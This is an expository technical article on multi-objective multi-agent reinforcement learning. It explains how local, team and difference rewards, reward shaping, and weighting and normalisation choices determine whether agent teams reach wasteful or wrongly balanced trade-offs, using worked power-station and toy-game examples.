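# How the Rewards Given to Individual Agents Shape the Trade-offs a Team Achieves

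## Several agents, several goals, one set of weights

Multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of how several programs, each learning by trial and error, can share a task that has more than one goal. Electricity supply is a common example. Suppose nine power stations must meet a region's demand hour by hour, and a separate program sets the output of each. A tenth station, which has no program, supplies any remaining demand. The cheapest way to run the ten stations produces high emissions, and reducing them to the minimum is expensive, so the operator has weighted the goals by importance, with 0.4 for fuel cost and 0.6 for emissions. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2018) trained programs on a simulation of such a system in *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The numbers below are imaginary.

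Each of the nine programs is an *agent*. At every step it observes part of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the *reward*. Over thousands of repetitions it shifts towards the actions that have brought higher rewards. The resulting rule for choosing actions from observations is its *policy*. The agent has no access to the operator's weights of 0.4 and 0.6, so they can affect its behaviour only if someone has built them into the reward. The choice of reward therefore matters a great deal for what the nine policies produce together.

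One program could in principle run all nine stations. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, point out that any fully cooperative team can be reduced to a single agent in this way, but that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With 101 output settings per station, nine stations have about 10¹⁸ combinations every hour. Using separate agents avoids this growth but creates a new problem, because the operator's weights describe the system as a whole and don't specify what each station should do. The best schedule might run two stations cheaply and dirtily all day and keep the other seven clean. Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from this gap, in which an outside "team preference" fixes the desired trade-off but does not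 determine how each agent should contribute to it.

### Three rewards for one station

The simplest option is a *local reward*, L, which depends only on the part of the system that the agent directly observes or controls. For station *i* it could be

Lᵢ = −(0.4 × station *i*'s cost + 0.6 × station *i*'s emissions).

The minus sign is there because agents seek higher rewards and the operator wants lower cost and emissions. Alternatively, every agent can receive the *team score*, G, also known as the global reward:

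G = −(0.4 × total cost + 0.6 × total emissions).

The *difference reward*, D, is the team score minus the score the team would have had if agent *i* had been absent or had done some fixed default thing, while everyone else did exactly what they did:

Dᵢ = G(all actions) − G(all actions, with agent *i*'s replaced by the default).

The second term is the *counterfactual*. For a power station the default might be to hold the previous hour's output.

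These rewards can differ widely within a single hour. In one example, station 5 cuts its output, and its own weighted cost and emissions fall by 4. The tenth station covers the missing power inefficiently, so its weighted cost and emissions rise by 7. In the same hour, the other eight agents make changes that improve the team score by 10. Under L, agent 5's reward rises by 4, so it learns to cut output even though this is bad for the team. Under G, its reward rises by 7 because of the other eight agents' changes, and it again learns to cut output. Under D, with "hold the previous output" as the default, those changes appear in both terms and cancel (assuming the effects simply add up). Agent 5 receives −3, the effect of its cut on the team score.

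Agent 5 would eventually discover that cutting output hurts, because the noise in G averages out over many hours, but learning this way is slow. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, describe the choice between L and G as a dilemma. A shared reward secures cooperation, but the noise in the learning signal grows with the number of agents. Separate local rewards are faster to learn from but can leave the team stuck with selfish, poor behaviour. Working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result is the *credit assignment* problem, and D is one answer to it. D is demanding because it requires computing the team score for a situation that never happened. As Mannion and colleagues acknowledge, that takes knowledge of everyone's actions and of the exact formula for G.

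### Five schedules

So far cost and emissions have appeared only after weighting, but what a team has achieved is easier to see when they are kept separate. A schedule's *objective vector* is the pair (cost, emissions). The table lists five invented schedules for one day, with both objectives scored from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

| Schedule | Cost | Emissions | Weighted sum (0.4 × cost + 0.6 × emissions) | Dominated by |
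|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 20 | 80 | 56 | none |
| Middle | 40 | 40 | 40 | none |
| Cleaner | 70 | 30 | 46 | none |
| Cleanest | 80 | 20 | 44 | none |
| Wasteful | 50 | 60 | 56 | Middle |

The fourth column shows the *weighted sum* of the objective values, using the operator's weights. The weighted sum is by far the most common *scalarisation*, a rule that turns several objective values into one number. Middle has the lowest sum, so this operator prefers it.

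One schedule *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Middle is both cheaper and cleaner than Wasteful, so Wasteful is a *dominated outcome*. Moving between any two of the other four improves one objective and worsens the other. These four make up the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates.

Changing the weights moves the preferred schedule along the front. Cheap becomes the best choice once cost carries more than two thirds of the weight, and Cleanest once it carries less than one third. Cleaner is also on the front, but no weights make it the best choice, because it beats Middle only when the weight on cost is below 0.25 and beats Cleanest only when that weight is above 0.5. Weighted sums cannot select points where the front bends inward, so an operator who prefers Cleaner needs a different scalarisation. De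 las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) note this limit in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, but use weighted sums anyway for their simplicity. Thakar (2026), in *Towards Multiagent Coordination under Multiple Objectives and Sparse Rewards*, objects more broadly that combining the objectives beforehand imposes preferences and may miss non-linear trade-offs.

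Agents that learn separately may settle at an *equilibrium*, a joint behaviour from which no agent can raise its own reward by changing alone. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Suppose the stations are running Wasteful, and the only way to reach Middle is for station 4 to raise its output and station 7 to lower its own in the same hour. Either change alone pushes the tenth station past its limits and makes the day worse. Then no agent gains by changing alone, even if all nine receive G. Mannion and colleagues stress that independent learners may reach an equilibrium but are not guaranteed to reach the joint policy with the best team score.

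With L or D the analysis changes again, because the agents no longer maximise the same number. Rădulescu and colleagues treat agents with different reward vectors as having individual interests even when they all apply identical weights. For example, nine stations that each minimise 0.4 × cost + 0.6 × emissions *for themselves* agree on how to trade cost against emissions, but they can still work against one another.

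### Waste and imbalance

If both weights are above zero, the schedule with the lowest weighted sum is never dominated, because any schedule that dominated it would have an even lower sum. A team that minimised the operator's sum would therefore land at the right point on the front. Real teams can miss that point in two ways.

A team that settles on Wasteful has reached a dominated outcome. Every operator with positive weights would prefer Middle, so the failure does not depend on the exact weights. A team that settles on Cheap has struck the *wrong balance*. No available schedule is better on both objectives, but Cheap suits an operator who puts more than two thirds of the weight on cost, and this one put 0.4. Somewhere between the operator's weights and the agents' behaviour, a unit of cost has come to count for more than the operator intended.

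Both schedules have a weighted sum of 56, against a best possible 40. The total alone shows that something is wrong but not what, and this matters because the remedies differ. Better coordination could get the team from Wasteful to Middle. A team at Cheap may already be coordinating perfectly well, in which case it makes sense to examine how its rewards weight emissions against cost.

Researchers can detect a dominated outcome by comparing its objective vector with those of other outcomes, ideally the whole front. If the front is unknown, they can only compare it with what other methods have found. A better schedule among those proves that the outcome is dominated, but not finding one is very weak evidence that it isn't.

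Researchers usually reduce this comparison to a single number, the *hypervolume*. It is measured from a reference point at least as bad as every schedule on both objectives, here (100, 100). Each schedule covers the rectangle between itself and that point, and the hypervolume of a set of schedules is the total area they cover, with overlaps counted once. Cheap, Middle and Cleanest together cover 4,400. Replacing Middle with Wasteful lowers the area to 3,400, so the hypervolume reflects the waste. De las Heras Molins and colleagues state the general property that a set which completely dominates another always has the greater hypervolume.

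A larger hypervolume does not imply dominance. On its own, Wasteful covers 2,000 and Cheap 1,600, although nothing dominates Cheap. This happens because the measure favours the middle of the range. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, add that the reference point is arbitrary and that hypervolume values do not correspond to any real-world notion of value.

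More importantly, hypervolume cannot detect a wrong balance, because its calculation does not use the weights. If an operator tries cost weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a team that behaves correctly delivers Cleanest, Middle and Cheap in that order, while a team that has the trade-off backwards delivers them in reverse order. Both teams produce the same set of schedules and therefore the same hypervolume of 4,400, but at weights of 0.2 and 0.8 the second team's weighted sum is 68 when it should be 32.

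*Expected utility*, another common measure, does use weights. It finds the best weighted value in the set for each of many possible weights, then averages those values. But it assumes that someone picks the best schedule for each setting of the weights, so the backwards team again gets a full score. A third measure, *sparsity*, depends only on the gaps between neighbouring solutions. Xia and Herrmann report these three measures in their October 2026 experiments.

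De las Heras Molins and colleagues showed that this blind spot has practical consequences. In three video games, they compared an agent that takes the weights as an input with two that ignore them. These were single agents, so credit assignment was not involved. In a multiplayer battle game, one of the agents that ignored the weights scored a hypervolume of 1.33, against 0.37 for the agent that used them, and it also scored higher on expected utility. It may well have been the better player, but neither measure showed that changing the weights had no effect on its behavior.

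To detect a wrong balance, a researcher must record which weights were used for each outcome. With one set of weights and a known front, the researcher can easily check that nothing dominates the outcome, then compare its weighted sum with the best on the front. Nothing dominates Cheap, but its sum misses the best by 16. Without a known front, a researcher can vary the weights and see whether each objective responds. De las Heras Molins and colleagues do this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when a larger weight on an objective always goes with a better result on it and −1 when a larger weight always goes with a worse result. In Tetris, the correlations for the three objectives were between 0.70 and 0.87. In Snake, one objective had a correlation of −0.66, so putting more weight on it tended to worsen the result.

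Rank correlation can also miss a consistent bias. A team that treated every weight on cost as somewhat larger than it was could still have a perfect rank correlation while favouring low cost too much at many settings. Only a comparison with the best weighted sum would reveal this bias.

### The question and the evidence

Which of these rewards lead a team to the outcome its designer's weights specify, and when one fails, is the result waste or imbalance? We begin with proofs, starting with those about *alignment*, which means that any change an agent makes to raise its own reward also raises the team score. We then cover the arithmetic of weights and scaling, which determines how a reward trades one objective against another, and finally equilibrium analysis of ways to divide a common payoff.

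The rest covers experiments, starting with crowding games because they are small enough for researchers to list every best outcome, which makes both failures visible. The power-station simulations that follow are closer to a real application but have no known front to compare with. After those are deep-learning benchmarks, where agents must estimate their credit from experience, and then tests on recorded air traffic and working wind farms.

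## When an agent's reward agrees with the team's score

Starting in 1999, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA's Ames Research Center developed a theory of rewards for large teams of learning agents. They had in mind systems such as satellite constellations and data networks, in which each part runs its own learning program. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they assume that these programs are good at raising whatever reward they receive, and ask which rewards then lead to a high score for the whole system. Their theory has a single team score, and later researchers extended it to several objectives.

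### Five machines

Splitting the team score among the agents, so that the shares add up to the whole, can fail to make their rewards agree with it. Suppose five agents each choose whether to run a machine. An agent's local reward L is 3 if it runs its machine and 0 if it doesn't, minus 1 for each other machine that is running. The team score G is the sum of the five local rewards. Each running machine adds 3 to its owner's reward and subtracts 1 from each of the other four, which changes G by 3 − 4 = −1. The team therefore does best when all five machines are idle, with a score of 0.

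Under L, an agent gains 3 by running its machine, whatever the others do, so all five run their machines. Each receives 3 − 4 = −1, and the team gets −5, the lowest score in the game. An agent that stopped alone would cut its own reward from −1 to −4.

The difference reward D, with "idle" as the default action, gives −1 to an agent that runs its machine and 0 to one that doesn't. So no agent runs its machine, and the team gets 0.

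How good a set of rewards is depends on how each agent's reward changes when that agent changes its own action, not on whether the rewards add up to the team score. In this game, the local rewards and the difference rewards both add up to G (five running machines would give five difference rewards of −1), so the sum doesn't distinguish them. If every agent received G itself, the rewards would add up to five times G, and still no agent would have a reason to run. Under L, the change in an agent's reward when it runs leaves out the 4 units that the other agents lose.

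*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) discusses the requirement that any change which raises every agent's reward at once must also raise the team score, G. Rewards that add up to G always meet this requirement, but it gives the team score little protection, because each agent changes its action when doing so improves its own reward, whether or not the other agents benefit.

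Road traffic can go wrong in the same way. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2002) describes six drivers travelling between two towns by two equally good routes. With three drivers on each route, each driver's cost is 83. A new shortcut then connects the two routes. The first driver to take it cuts their own cost from 83 to 81 but raises the total for all six from 498 to 524. At the new equilibrium, each driver's cost is 92. The shortcut has made every driver worse off, even though their individual costs add up to the total that a planner would want to minimise. In the paper's simulated data networks, routers that each chose the lowest-cost path for their own packets produced costs up to 32% higher per packet than routers whose rewards followed the theory.

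### The definition of alignment

Wolpert and colleagues replace the faulty requirement with a condition on one agent at a time. Let *z* describe everything that all the agents do, including what follows from it over time, and let gᵢ be agent *i*'s reward. The system is *factored*, or aligned, if for every agent *i*

gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′)

for all pairs *z* and *z′* that start out differing only in agent *i*'s part. The condition places no limits on what the change does to the other agents' rewards. It also has nothing to do with changes that several agents make together.

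In an aligned system, a joint behaviour that gives the highest possible G is an equilibrium. No agent can raise G by changing alone, so no agent can raise its own reward that way either. In the five-machine game under L, the best joint behaviour isn't an equilibrium, since any agent would gain 3 by leaving it. Even in an aligned system, an equilibrium may not be the best joint behaviour. The Wasteful schedule, for example, was an equilibrium even when every station received G.

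Giving every agent G is aligned by definition. Difference rewards need a short proof. They descend from what Wolpert and his co-authors named the *wonderful life utility*, after the Frank Capra film whose hero sees what his town would have been like without him:

WLUᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z with agent *i*'s part clamped).

*Clamping* means overwriting the agent's part of the description with a fixed value, originally zero. If the agent's action also affects other things later, the designer has to clamp those too. Wolpert and colleagues call everything the action affects its *effect set*.

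Once the designer has clamped the whole effect set, agent *i*'s choices can't affect the second term, so any change in its action moves WLUᵢ and G by the same amount. Tumer and Wolpert show more generally in *A Survey of Collectives* that subtracting any quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's own action from G leaves a reward aligned with G. The default action can therefore be anything, as long as it is fixed. If the default in the machine game were "run" instead of "idle", D would be 0 for running and +1 for idling, and nobody would run.

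The clamped situation doesn't have to be physically possible. Wolpert and Tumer regard this as a major strength, because the designer never has to work out how the rest of the system would have reacted to the agent's absence. The designer needs only a full record of what happened, the effect set and the formula for G.

### Learnability

If G and D are both aligned, the case for D has to rest on something else. Wolpert and colleagues measure it with *learnability*, the ratio

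λᵢ = ‖∇ᵢ gᵢ‖ / ‖∇₋ᵢ gᵢ‖.

The numerator is the size of the reward's gradient with respect to agent *i*'s own choices, which measures how strongly the reward responds to them. The denominator is the same quantity for the other agents' choices. To apply this to the machines, suppose each one has a dial from 0 (idle) to 1 (running), with costs and benefits proportional to the setting.

| Reward | Effect of running on own reward | Learnability | Team score at equilibrium |
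|---|---|---|---|
| L | +3 | 3 / 2 = 1.5 | −5 |
| G | −1 | 1 / 2 = 0.5 | 0 |
| D | −1 | no limit (others have no effect) | 0 |

The 2 in the denominators is the length of a gradient with four entries of size 1, one for each of the other agents. L is three times as learnable as G, so agents rewarded with L would quickly learn to do the wrong thing. A designer therefore has to check both whether a reward agrees with the team's score and how learnable it is.

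Agents learn more slowly when their rewards have low learnability. Suppose the other four agents run their machines at random half the time. Under G, agent 1's choice changes its reward by 1, while the others' choices make that reward vary with a standard deviation of 1. The agent has to try each action about 8 times before the difference in average reward between running and idling reaches twice its standard error. With 400 other agents, each of which lowers G by 1 when it runs, the standard deviation rises to 10 and the agent needs about 800 tries of each action. Under D, one try of each action is enough for a team of any size.

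D cancels the noise completely here only because the costs simply add up. In general, Wolpert and colleagues show that the learnability of the wonderful life utility exceeds that of G by the factor

‖∇₋ᵢ G(z)‖ / ‖∇₋ᵢ G(z) − ∇₋ᵢ G(z clamped)‖.

When an agent is a small part of the system, removing it barely changes how G responds to the other agents, so the two terms in the denominator nearly cancel and the factor is large. In a crowding game with 168 agents, the factor was about 11. But Tumer and Wolpert note that, in general, rewards can't be both aligned for every agent and completely free of the other agents' influence.

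The choice of default action affects how much noise remains. Under mild approximations, the best thing to subtract is the average of G over the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one. Tumer and Wolpert call the result the *aristocrat utility*. Wolpert and Lawson (2001) point out in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics* that this reward is circular, because an agent that receives it will change its behaviour, which changes the probabilities, so the reward no longer matches what the agent does. A fixed default avoids this problem. According to Tumer and Wolpert, a default close to the agent's average action almost always gives a far better team score than removing the agent. For a power station, that would suggest using a typical output as the default instead of zero.

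### One proof for every objective

Colby and Tumer showed in *An Evolutionary Game Theoretic Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions* (2015) that, in games with two players and a single score, replacing G with D doesn't change the order of the expected returns, so the equilibria stay the same. In 2018 Mannion and colleagues extended the result to any number of agents and objectives.

Their proof fixes the state *s* and the actions of everyone except agent *i*. Suppose that, on some objective *c*, action 1 is better for the team than action 2:

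G_c(s, others, action 1) > G_c(s, others, action 2).

The counterfactual for objective *c* doesn't depend on agent *i*'s action, so it is the same number, K_c, on both sides. Subtracting it preserves the inequality:

G_c(s, others, action 1) − K_c > G_c(s, others, action 2) − K_c.

The two sides are now agent *i*'s difference rewards for the two actions. The argument holds for each objective separately, so if no other action dominates action 1 under G, none dominates it under D. It also holds for a weighted sum, provided that G and D use the same weights and scaling, because the weighted constants add up to one constant.

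This is essentially the 1999 argument, repeated once per objective. It is sound, but it compares only one agent's actions while the others' actions stay fixed. Across whole-team outcomes, D does not rank correctly. In the machine game, agent 1's difference reward is 0 both when nobody runs and when only the other four run, but the team scores 0 in the first case and −4 in the second. The statement that D "preserves the Pareto relation" therefore applies only to each agent's options in a given situation, and does not guarantee that a team trained on D will reach the Pareto front.

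*A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions* (Colby and Tumer, 2015), a second paper from the same year, examines how D changes the course of learning. It uses a model of two populations in which the probability of each action grows or shrinks in proportion to its payoff divided by the average payoff. Its version of D subtracts the average over the agent's own actions, then adds the largest payoff in the game to keep everything positive. Colby and Tumer prove that if the best action currently pays less than average, its probability at the next step is higher under D than under G. The best action can pay less than average when the best joint action pays off only if both agents choose it.

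This happens because their D adds the same positive amount to every action's payoff, which pulls the ratio of each payoff to the average towards 1. If the best action pays 2, the average is 4 and the added amount is 4, the action's probability halves under G but falls only to three quarters of its value under D. That gives the other agent more time to find its half of the solution. D also slows the rise in the best action's probability once that action pays more than average. If it pays 6, with the average and added amount unchanged, its probability is multiplied by 1.5 under G and by 1.25 under D. In this model, D therefore slows learning, which helps when the best joint action is hard to find and delays the team when it is easy to find.

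### Where the guarantee ends

The proof by Mannion and colleagues assumes that transitions are deterministic, rewards arrive immediately, only one agent changes at a time, and the agent can't influence the counterfactual. Most learning systems violate at least one of these assumptions.

Independent learners all change their actions at once. Suppose five agents each control an idle machine, and the team scores 10 if exactly one machine runs and 0 otherwise. Under both G and D, each agent would gain 10 by starting its machine while the others stay idle. If all five start in the same step, the team still scores 0, and no agent can now raise the score by stopping alone. Alignment only covers changes an agent makes while the others stay still, and each agent's change would have helped in that case.

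Delayed effects cause a different problem. Suppose agent 1 can repair a shared pump, which lowers the team score by 1 in the first hour but raises it by 5 in the second, for a net gain of 4. An hourly difference reward gives the agent −1 for the first hour. In the second hour, the counterfactual replaces only the agent's action in that hour and leaves the pump repaired, so the 5 appears in both terms and cancels. The agent's total is −1, so it learns not to repair the pump. Clamping the effect set solves this because it also resets the pump to "broken", which gives the agent the full 4.

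It can be hard, though, to find the effect set and calculate what the system would have done after a different first move. Wolpert and Lawson found a shortcut for linear systems, in which a matrix *C* turns the agents' starting actions into the final state. Agent *i*'s contribution is its action times the *i*-th column of *C*, and subtracting this from the observed final state gives the counterfactual without rerunning the system. They also report that in simulations with 50 agents, certain rewards that were not aligned but had less noise consistently beat the aligned ones. Wolpert and Tumer had likewise been willing to leave minor effects out of the effect set to get a clearer signal. A designer may well gain by giving up some alignment for less noise, but the proofs don't establish how much misalignment is safe.

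Random transitions are less of a problem, at least when rewards are immediate. If the average value of the counterfactual doesn't depend on the agent's action, subtracting it doesn't change how the agent's actions rank by average reward. Both terms of D still need to use the same random events. If actual demand jumps in some hour and the counterfactual assumes ordinary demand, the effect of the jump stays in D as noise. Wolpert and colleagues avoid the issue by including every relevant variable in the description of the system, which makes the system deterministic. Their approach covers anything that runs on a digital computer.

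The last condition fails in Mannion and colleagues' power-station simulation, which calculates the counterfactual by assuming that the station holds its output from the previous hour. The theorem applies within a single hour, when that output is a fixed number, but over a whole day the output isn't fixed because the agent chose it.

Suppose a station starts on low output and runs for two hours, and demand falls after the first hour. High output lowers the team score by 2 in hour 1 and by 10 in hour 2. Low output does not lower the score in either hour.

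| Station's output | Total G | D, hour 1 | D, hour 2 | Total D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High, then low | −2 | −2 | 0 − (−10) = 10 | 8 |

The second schedule is worse for the team but much better for the agent, which earns 10 in hour 2 for correcting a problem it created in hour 1. Discounting future rewards doesn't remove the incentive. With the discount factor of 0.75 per hour used in Mannion and colleagues' power-station experiments, the second schedule still earns 5.5, compared with 0 for the first. With a fixed default of low output, the second schedule would earn −2, matching the team score. This example doesn't show that their agents learned to exploit the baseline, but the ordering theorem doesn't rule that out, so any claim that D succeeds in that simulation has to rest on the experimental results.

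### Adding a bonus without changing the goal

*Reward shaping* is another way to speed up learning. It keeps the original reward and adds a bonus that steers the agent towards promising behaviour. If the bonus is poorly designed, the agent can end up pursuing it instead of the goal. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a destination. The program learned to ride in circles instead, because it earned more by collecting the bonus for staying balanced.

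Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a safer form in 1999, *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that look promising. Moving from *s* to *s′* then earns the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor that the agent already applies to future rewards. Over a long run the discounted bonuses are

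[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term that follows it, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy that starts from s₀ gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy is still the best, and the agent can no longer collect extra reward by riding in circles. If the task stops after a set number of steps, the potential of the final state also remains, and Grześ showed in 2017 that this potential must be zero for the guarantee to hold.

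The 2017 paper applies this sum to each objective separately. Every policy's value on objective *c* shifts by the same amount, −Φ_c(s₀), so each policy still dominates the same policies as before, and the Pareto front contains the same policies. Unlike the ordering theorem for D, this result covers total rewards over time.

In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011), Devlin and Kudenko proved that shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged when there are several agents. With everyone else's policies fixed, shaping changes the value of all of an agent's options by the same amount, so its best response stays the same. The early proofs assumed a fixed potential, but Devlin and Kudenko removed that restriction in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012), so a designer can adjust the potential during learning.

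Shaping also needs less information than D, because the agent only has to receive the value of G. But the designer has to find a useful potential, which gets harder as the task becomes more complex. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) combines the two ideas by using the counterfactual from D as the potential. This requires no special knowledge of the task and keeps the guarantee about equilibria, but the designer again has to calculate the counterfactual.

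Shaping with a potential keeps the same equilibria, but it can change which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko proved that shaping is equivalent to giving an agent different starting estimates of how good each state is. For a single agent, poor starting estimates at worst slow learning. In a team, they change what each agent tries early on, which changes what the others experience and learn from. In Devlin and Kudenko's experiments, shaping altered the joint policy the agents settled on. Depending on the potential, a team can reach a better or worse equilibrium than it would have without shaping.

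When there are several objectives, the choice of potential can also affect the balance between them. Suppose the agents running two power stations can reach either of two equilibria on the Pareto front, one cheap but dirty and the other clean but expensive. A potential that favours low output from the dirtier station could lead the agents to the clean equilibrium, even if the cheap one scores better under the operator's weights. Mannion and colleagues report that some potentials lead agents to policies that favour one objective over another, and suggest that designers might use this deliberately to express a preference.

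## How weights, scaling and order of calculation change the trade-off

The proof that D ranks an agent's actions in the same order as G covers a weighted sum only if both rewards use the same weights and scaling. Experimenters don't always meet that condition. To turn several objectives into one reward per agent, they must subtract the counterfactual, scale the objectives, combine them and add up the results over time, but they can do so in different orders. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum on one common scale. With most other rules, it changes the *exchange rate*, the amount of one objective that adds as much to the reward as one unit of another.

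### Weighted sums

Suppose a team has two scores, G₁ and G₂, both better when higher, with weights w₁ and w₂. K₁ and K₂ are the same scores in one agent's counterfactual. If the designer combines the scores first and subtracts afterwards, the agent receives

(w₁G₁ + w₂G₂) − (w₁K₁ + w₂K₂) = w₁(G₁ − K₁) + w₂(G₂ − K₂).

The right-hand side is the weighted sum of the agent's two difference rewards, D₁ and D₂. Both orders of calculation therefore give the same number, and the agent's reward keeps the designer's weights. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, one unit of G₂ is worth 1.5 units of G₁ in both the team score and the agent's reward. The designer can also record D₁ and D₂ once and try many weights later. Some deep-learning methods likewise keep a separate estimate for each objective (a vector-valued critic) and apply the weights last.

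The local reward L can mislead an agent even when it uses the same weights, because it applies them only to the agent's own results. This happened to station 5 in the opening example.

### Products

Some designers multiply the objectives instead of adding them, because a product favours balanced outcomes. Suppose the team scores (0.6, 0.5) with the agent and (0.5, 0.6) without it. The product is 0.30 in both cases, so the *difference of the products* is 0, and the agent has neither helped nor harmed the team. The differences on the two objectives are 0.1 and −0.1, so the *product of the differences* is −0.01.

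Writing each team score as the counterfactual plus the agent's difference shows what separates the two:

G₁G₂ − K₁K₂ = K₂D₁ + K₁D₂ + D₁D₂.

In the first two terms, each difference is multiplied by the team's score on the *other* objective, so an agent gets a larger reward for improving whichever objective is weaker. The product of the differences appears only in the last term, which is the smallest when an agent is a small part of the team. If both counterfactual scores are 0.5 and the agent adds 0.01 to each objective, the first two terms are 0.005 each and the last is 0.0001.

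The next table compares four actions for one agent, all with the counterfactual (0.5, 0.6). The last column shows the product of the differences after each is rescaled so that −0.2 becomes 0 and 0.2 becomes 1.

| Team scores | Agent's differences | Difference of products | Product of differences | Product of rescaled differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.60) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0.60, 0.50) | (0.10, −0.10) | 0 | −0.010 | 0.19 |
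| (0.40, 0.50) | (−0.10, −0.10) | −0.100 | +0.010 | 0.06 |
| (0.65, 0.50) | (0.15, −0.10) | +0.025 | −0.015 | 0.22 |

The difference of products is aligned with the team's product because it subtracts a quantity that the agent can't affect. The third action harms both objectives but has the highest product of differences, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. An agent rewarded with the product of differences would therefore learn to be wasteful.

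Rescaling removes that problem because, as long as the rescaled values stay above zero, improving one difference without worsening the other always raises their product. But the agent's reward can still favour the wrong trade-off. The fourth action raises the team's product from 0.30 to 0.325, yet the agent earns 0.22 for taking it and 0.25 for doing nothing.

Yliniemi and Tumer, in *Multi-Objective Multiagent Credit Assignment Through Difference Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), compared a weighted sum of the differences with their product, which they call the hypervolume because two scores multiplied together give the area of a rectangle. Their pseudocode takes a difference for each objective, with each objective scaled to run from 0 to 1, and then combines the differences, although its heading, "Difference Reward of Dominated Hypervolume", suggests that the subtraction comes last.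 Mannion, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Objective Dynamic Dispatch Optimisation using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also started from a separate difference for each objective when they tried both the weighted sum and the product on power stations.

The designer also can't weight the scores in a product by multiplying them by constants. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would multiply every product by 0.24, leaving the ranking unchanged. The weights would have to be exponents, and Yliniemi and Tumer's product has none.

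Their transport task shows how much the choice between sum and product can matter. In it, 50 simulated robots attached to a load had to bring it to a goal quickly while pushing as little as possible. At each step, a robot could push in one of eight directions or not push. Over 30 runs, teams that learned from the product of differences found solutions that dominated everything the other teams found. The sum of differences did better than the sum of team scores but only about as well as the product of team scores, so combining the objectives better helped about as much as better credit assignment. But in the crowding game that Yliniemi and Tumer also tested, the sum did better than the product.

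The transport results can't show whether a team follows its designer's weights, because the weights were part of the training method and not a fixed preference. For the weighted sum, Yliniemi and Tumer started training with all the weight on closeness to the goal and steadily shifted all of it to saving effort, because robots that started with too much weight on effort learned to do nothing.

In the published formulas, a robot's effort score is 0 when it pushes and 1 when it doesn't, so multiplying the scores gives a pushing robot a reward of 0 wherever the load goes. Robots with that reward would have no reason to push, yet these robots learned to deliver the load. Yliniemi and Tumer presumably rescaled the effort score to keep it above zero. Such a shift would not affect the trade-off in a sum, because it would add the same amount to every action's reward, but in a product it changes how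 much effort counts relative to delivering the load.

### Scaling each reward by its own range

Objectives often come in different units, such as dollars of fuel and pounds of emissions. A common solution is to *normalise* each objective by subtracting its lowest value and dividing by its range:

normalised score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

When the designer multiplies this by a weight w, each original unit of the objective contributes w divided by the range. The minimum adds the same constant to every outcome, so it doesn't affect the ranking (unless agents can end a run early, in which case a constant at every step also rewards or punishes long runs). The effective weight is therefore

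effective weight = w / range.

This causes a problem when an experimenter compares L, G and D and scales each by its own range. A single station's cost and emissions vary much less than the whole team's, and the two ranges need not shrink in the same proportion. In the invented case below, all three rewards give cost and emissions a stated weight of 0.5 each. The last column gives the reward for an action that saves 3 units of cost and adds 1 unit of emissions, both at the agent's own station.

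| Reward | Range of cost | Range of emissions | Effective weights (cost, emissions) | Units of cost worth one unit of emissions | Reward for the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 5 | 20 | 0.100, 0.025 | 0.25 | +0.275 |
| G | 100 | 100 | 0.005, 0.005 | 1 | +0.010 |
| D | 20 | 5 | 0.025, 0.100 | 4 | −0.025 |

The action improves the team score, but an agent rewarded with D learns to avoid it. This misalignment comes entirely from the ranges, not from the subtraction.

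Exchange rates of 0.25, 1 and 4 correspond to weights on cost of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A team that followed these weights perfectly would choose Cheap, Middle and Cleanest respectively from the five schedules in the opening example. No other schedule dominates any of these three, so the result is a wrong balance without any waste. An experimenter could easily attribute the wrong balance to credit assignment, since the stated weights were the same throughout.

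The remedy is to scale D by the ranges of the team score. If R is the team's range on an objective, then

(G − minimum)/R − (K − minimum)/R = D/R.

With the team's ranges of 100 and 100, the agent now receives +0.010 for the action, which equals the change in G. If rewards this small slow learning, the designer can multiply the whole reward by 20 or any other positive constant, because this doesn't change the exchange rate.

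The team's own range matters too. Equal weights on normalised objectives mean that the full range of cost matters as much as the full range of emissions. If someone records the worst possible emissions as 400 instead of 100, each unit of emissions counts a quarter as much, and the team's preferred schedule moves from Middle to Cheap. Reporting the weights without the ranges is therefore incomplete.

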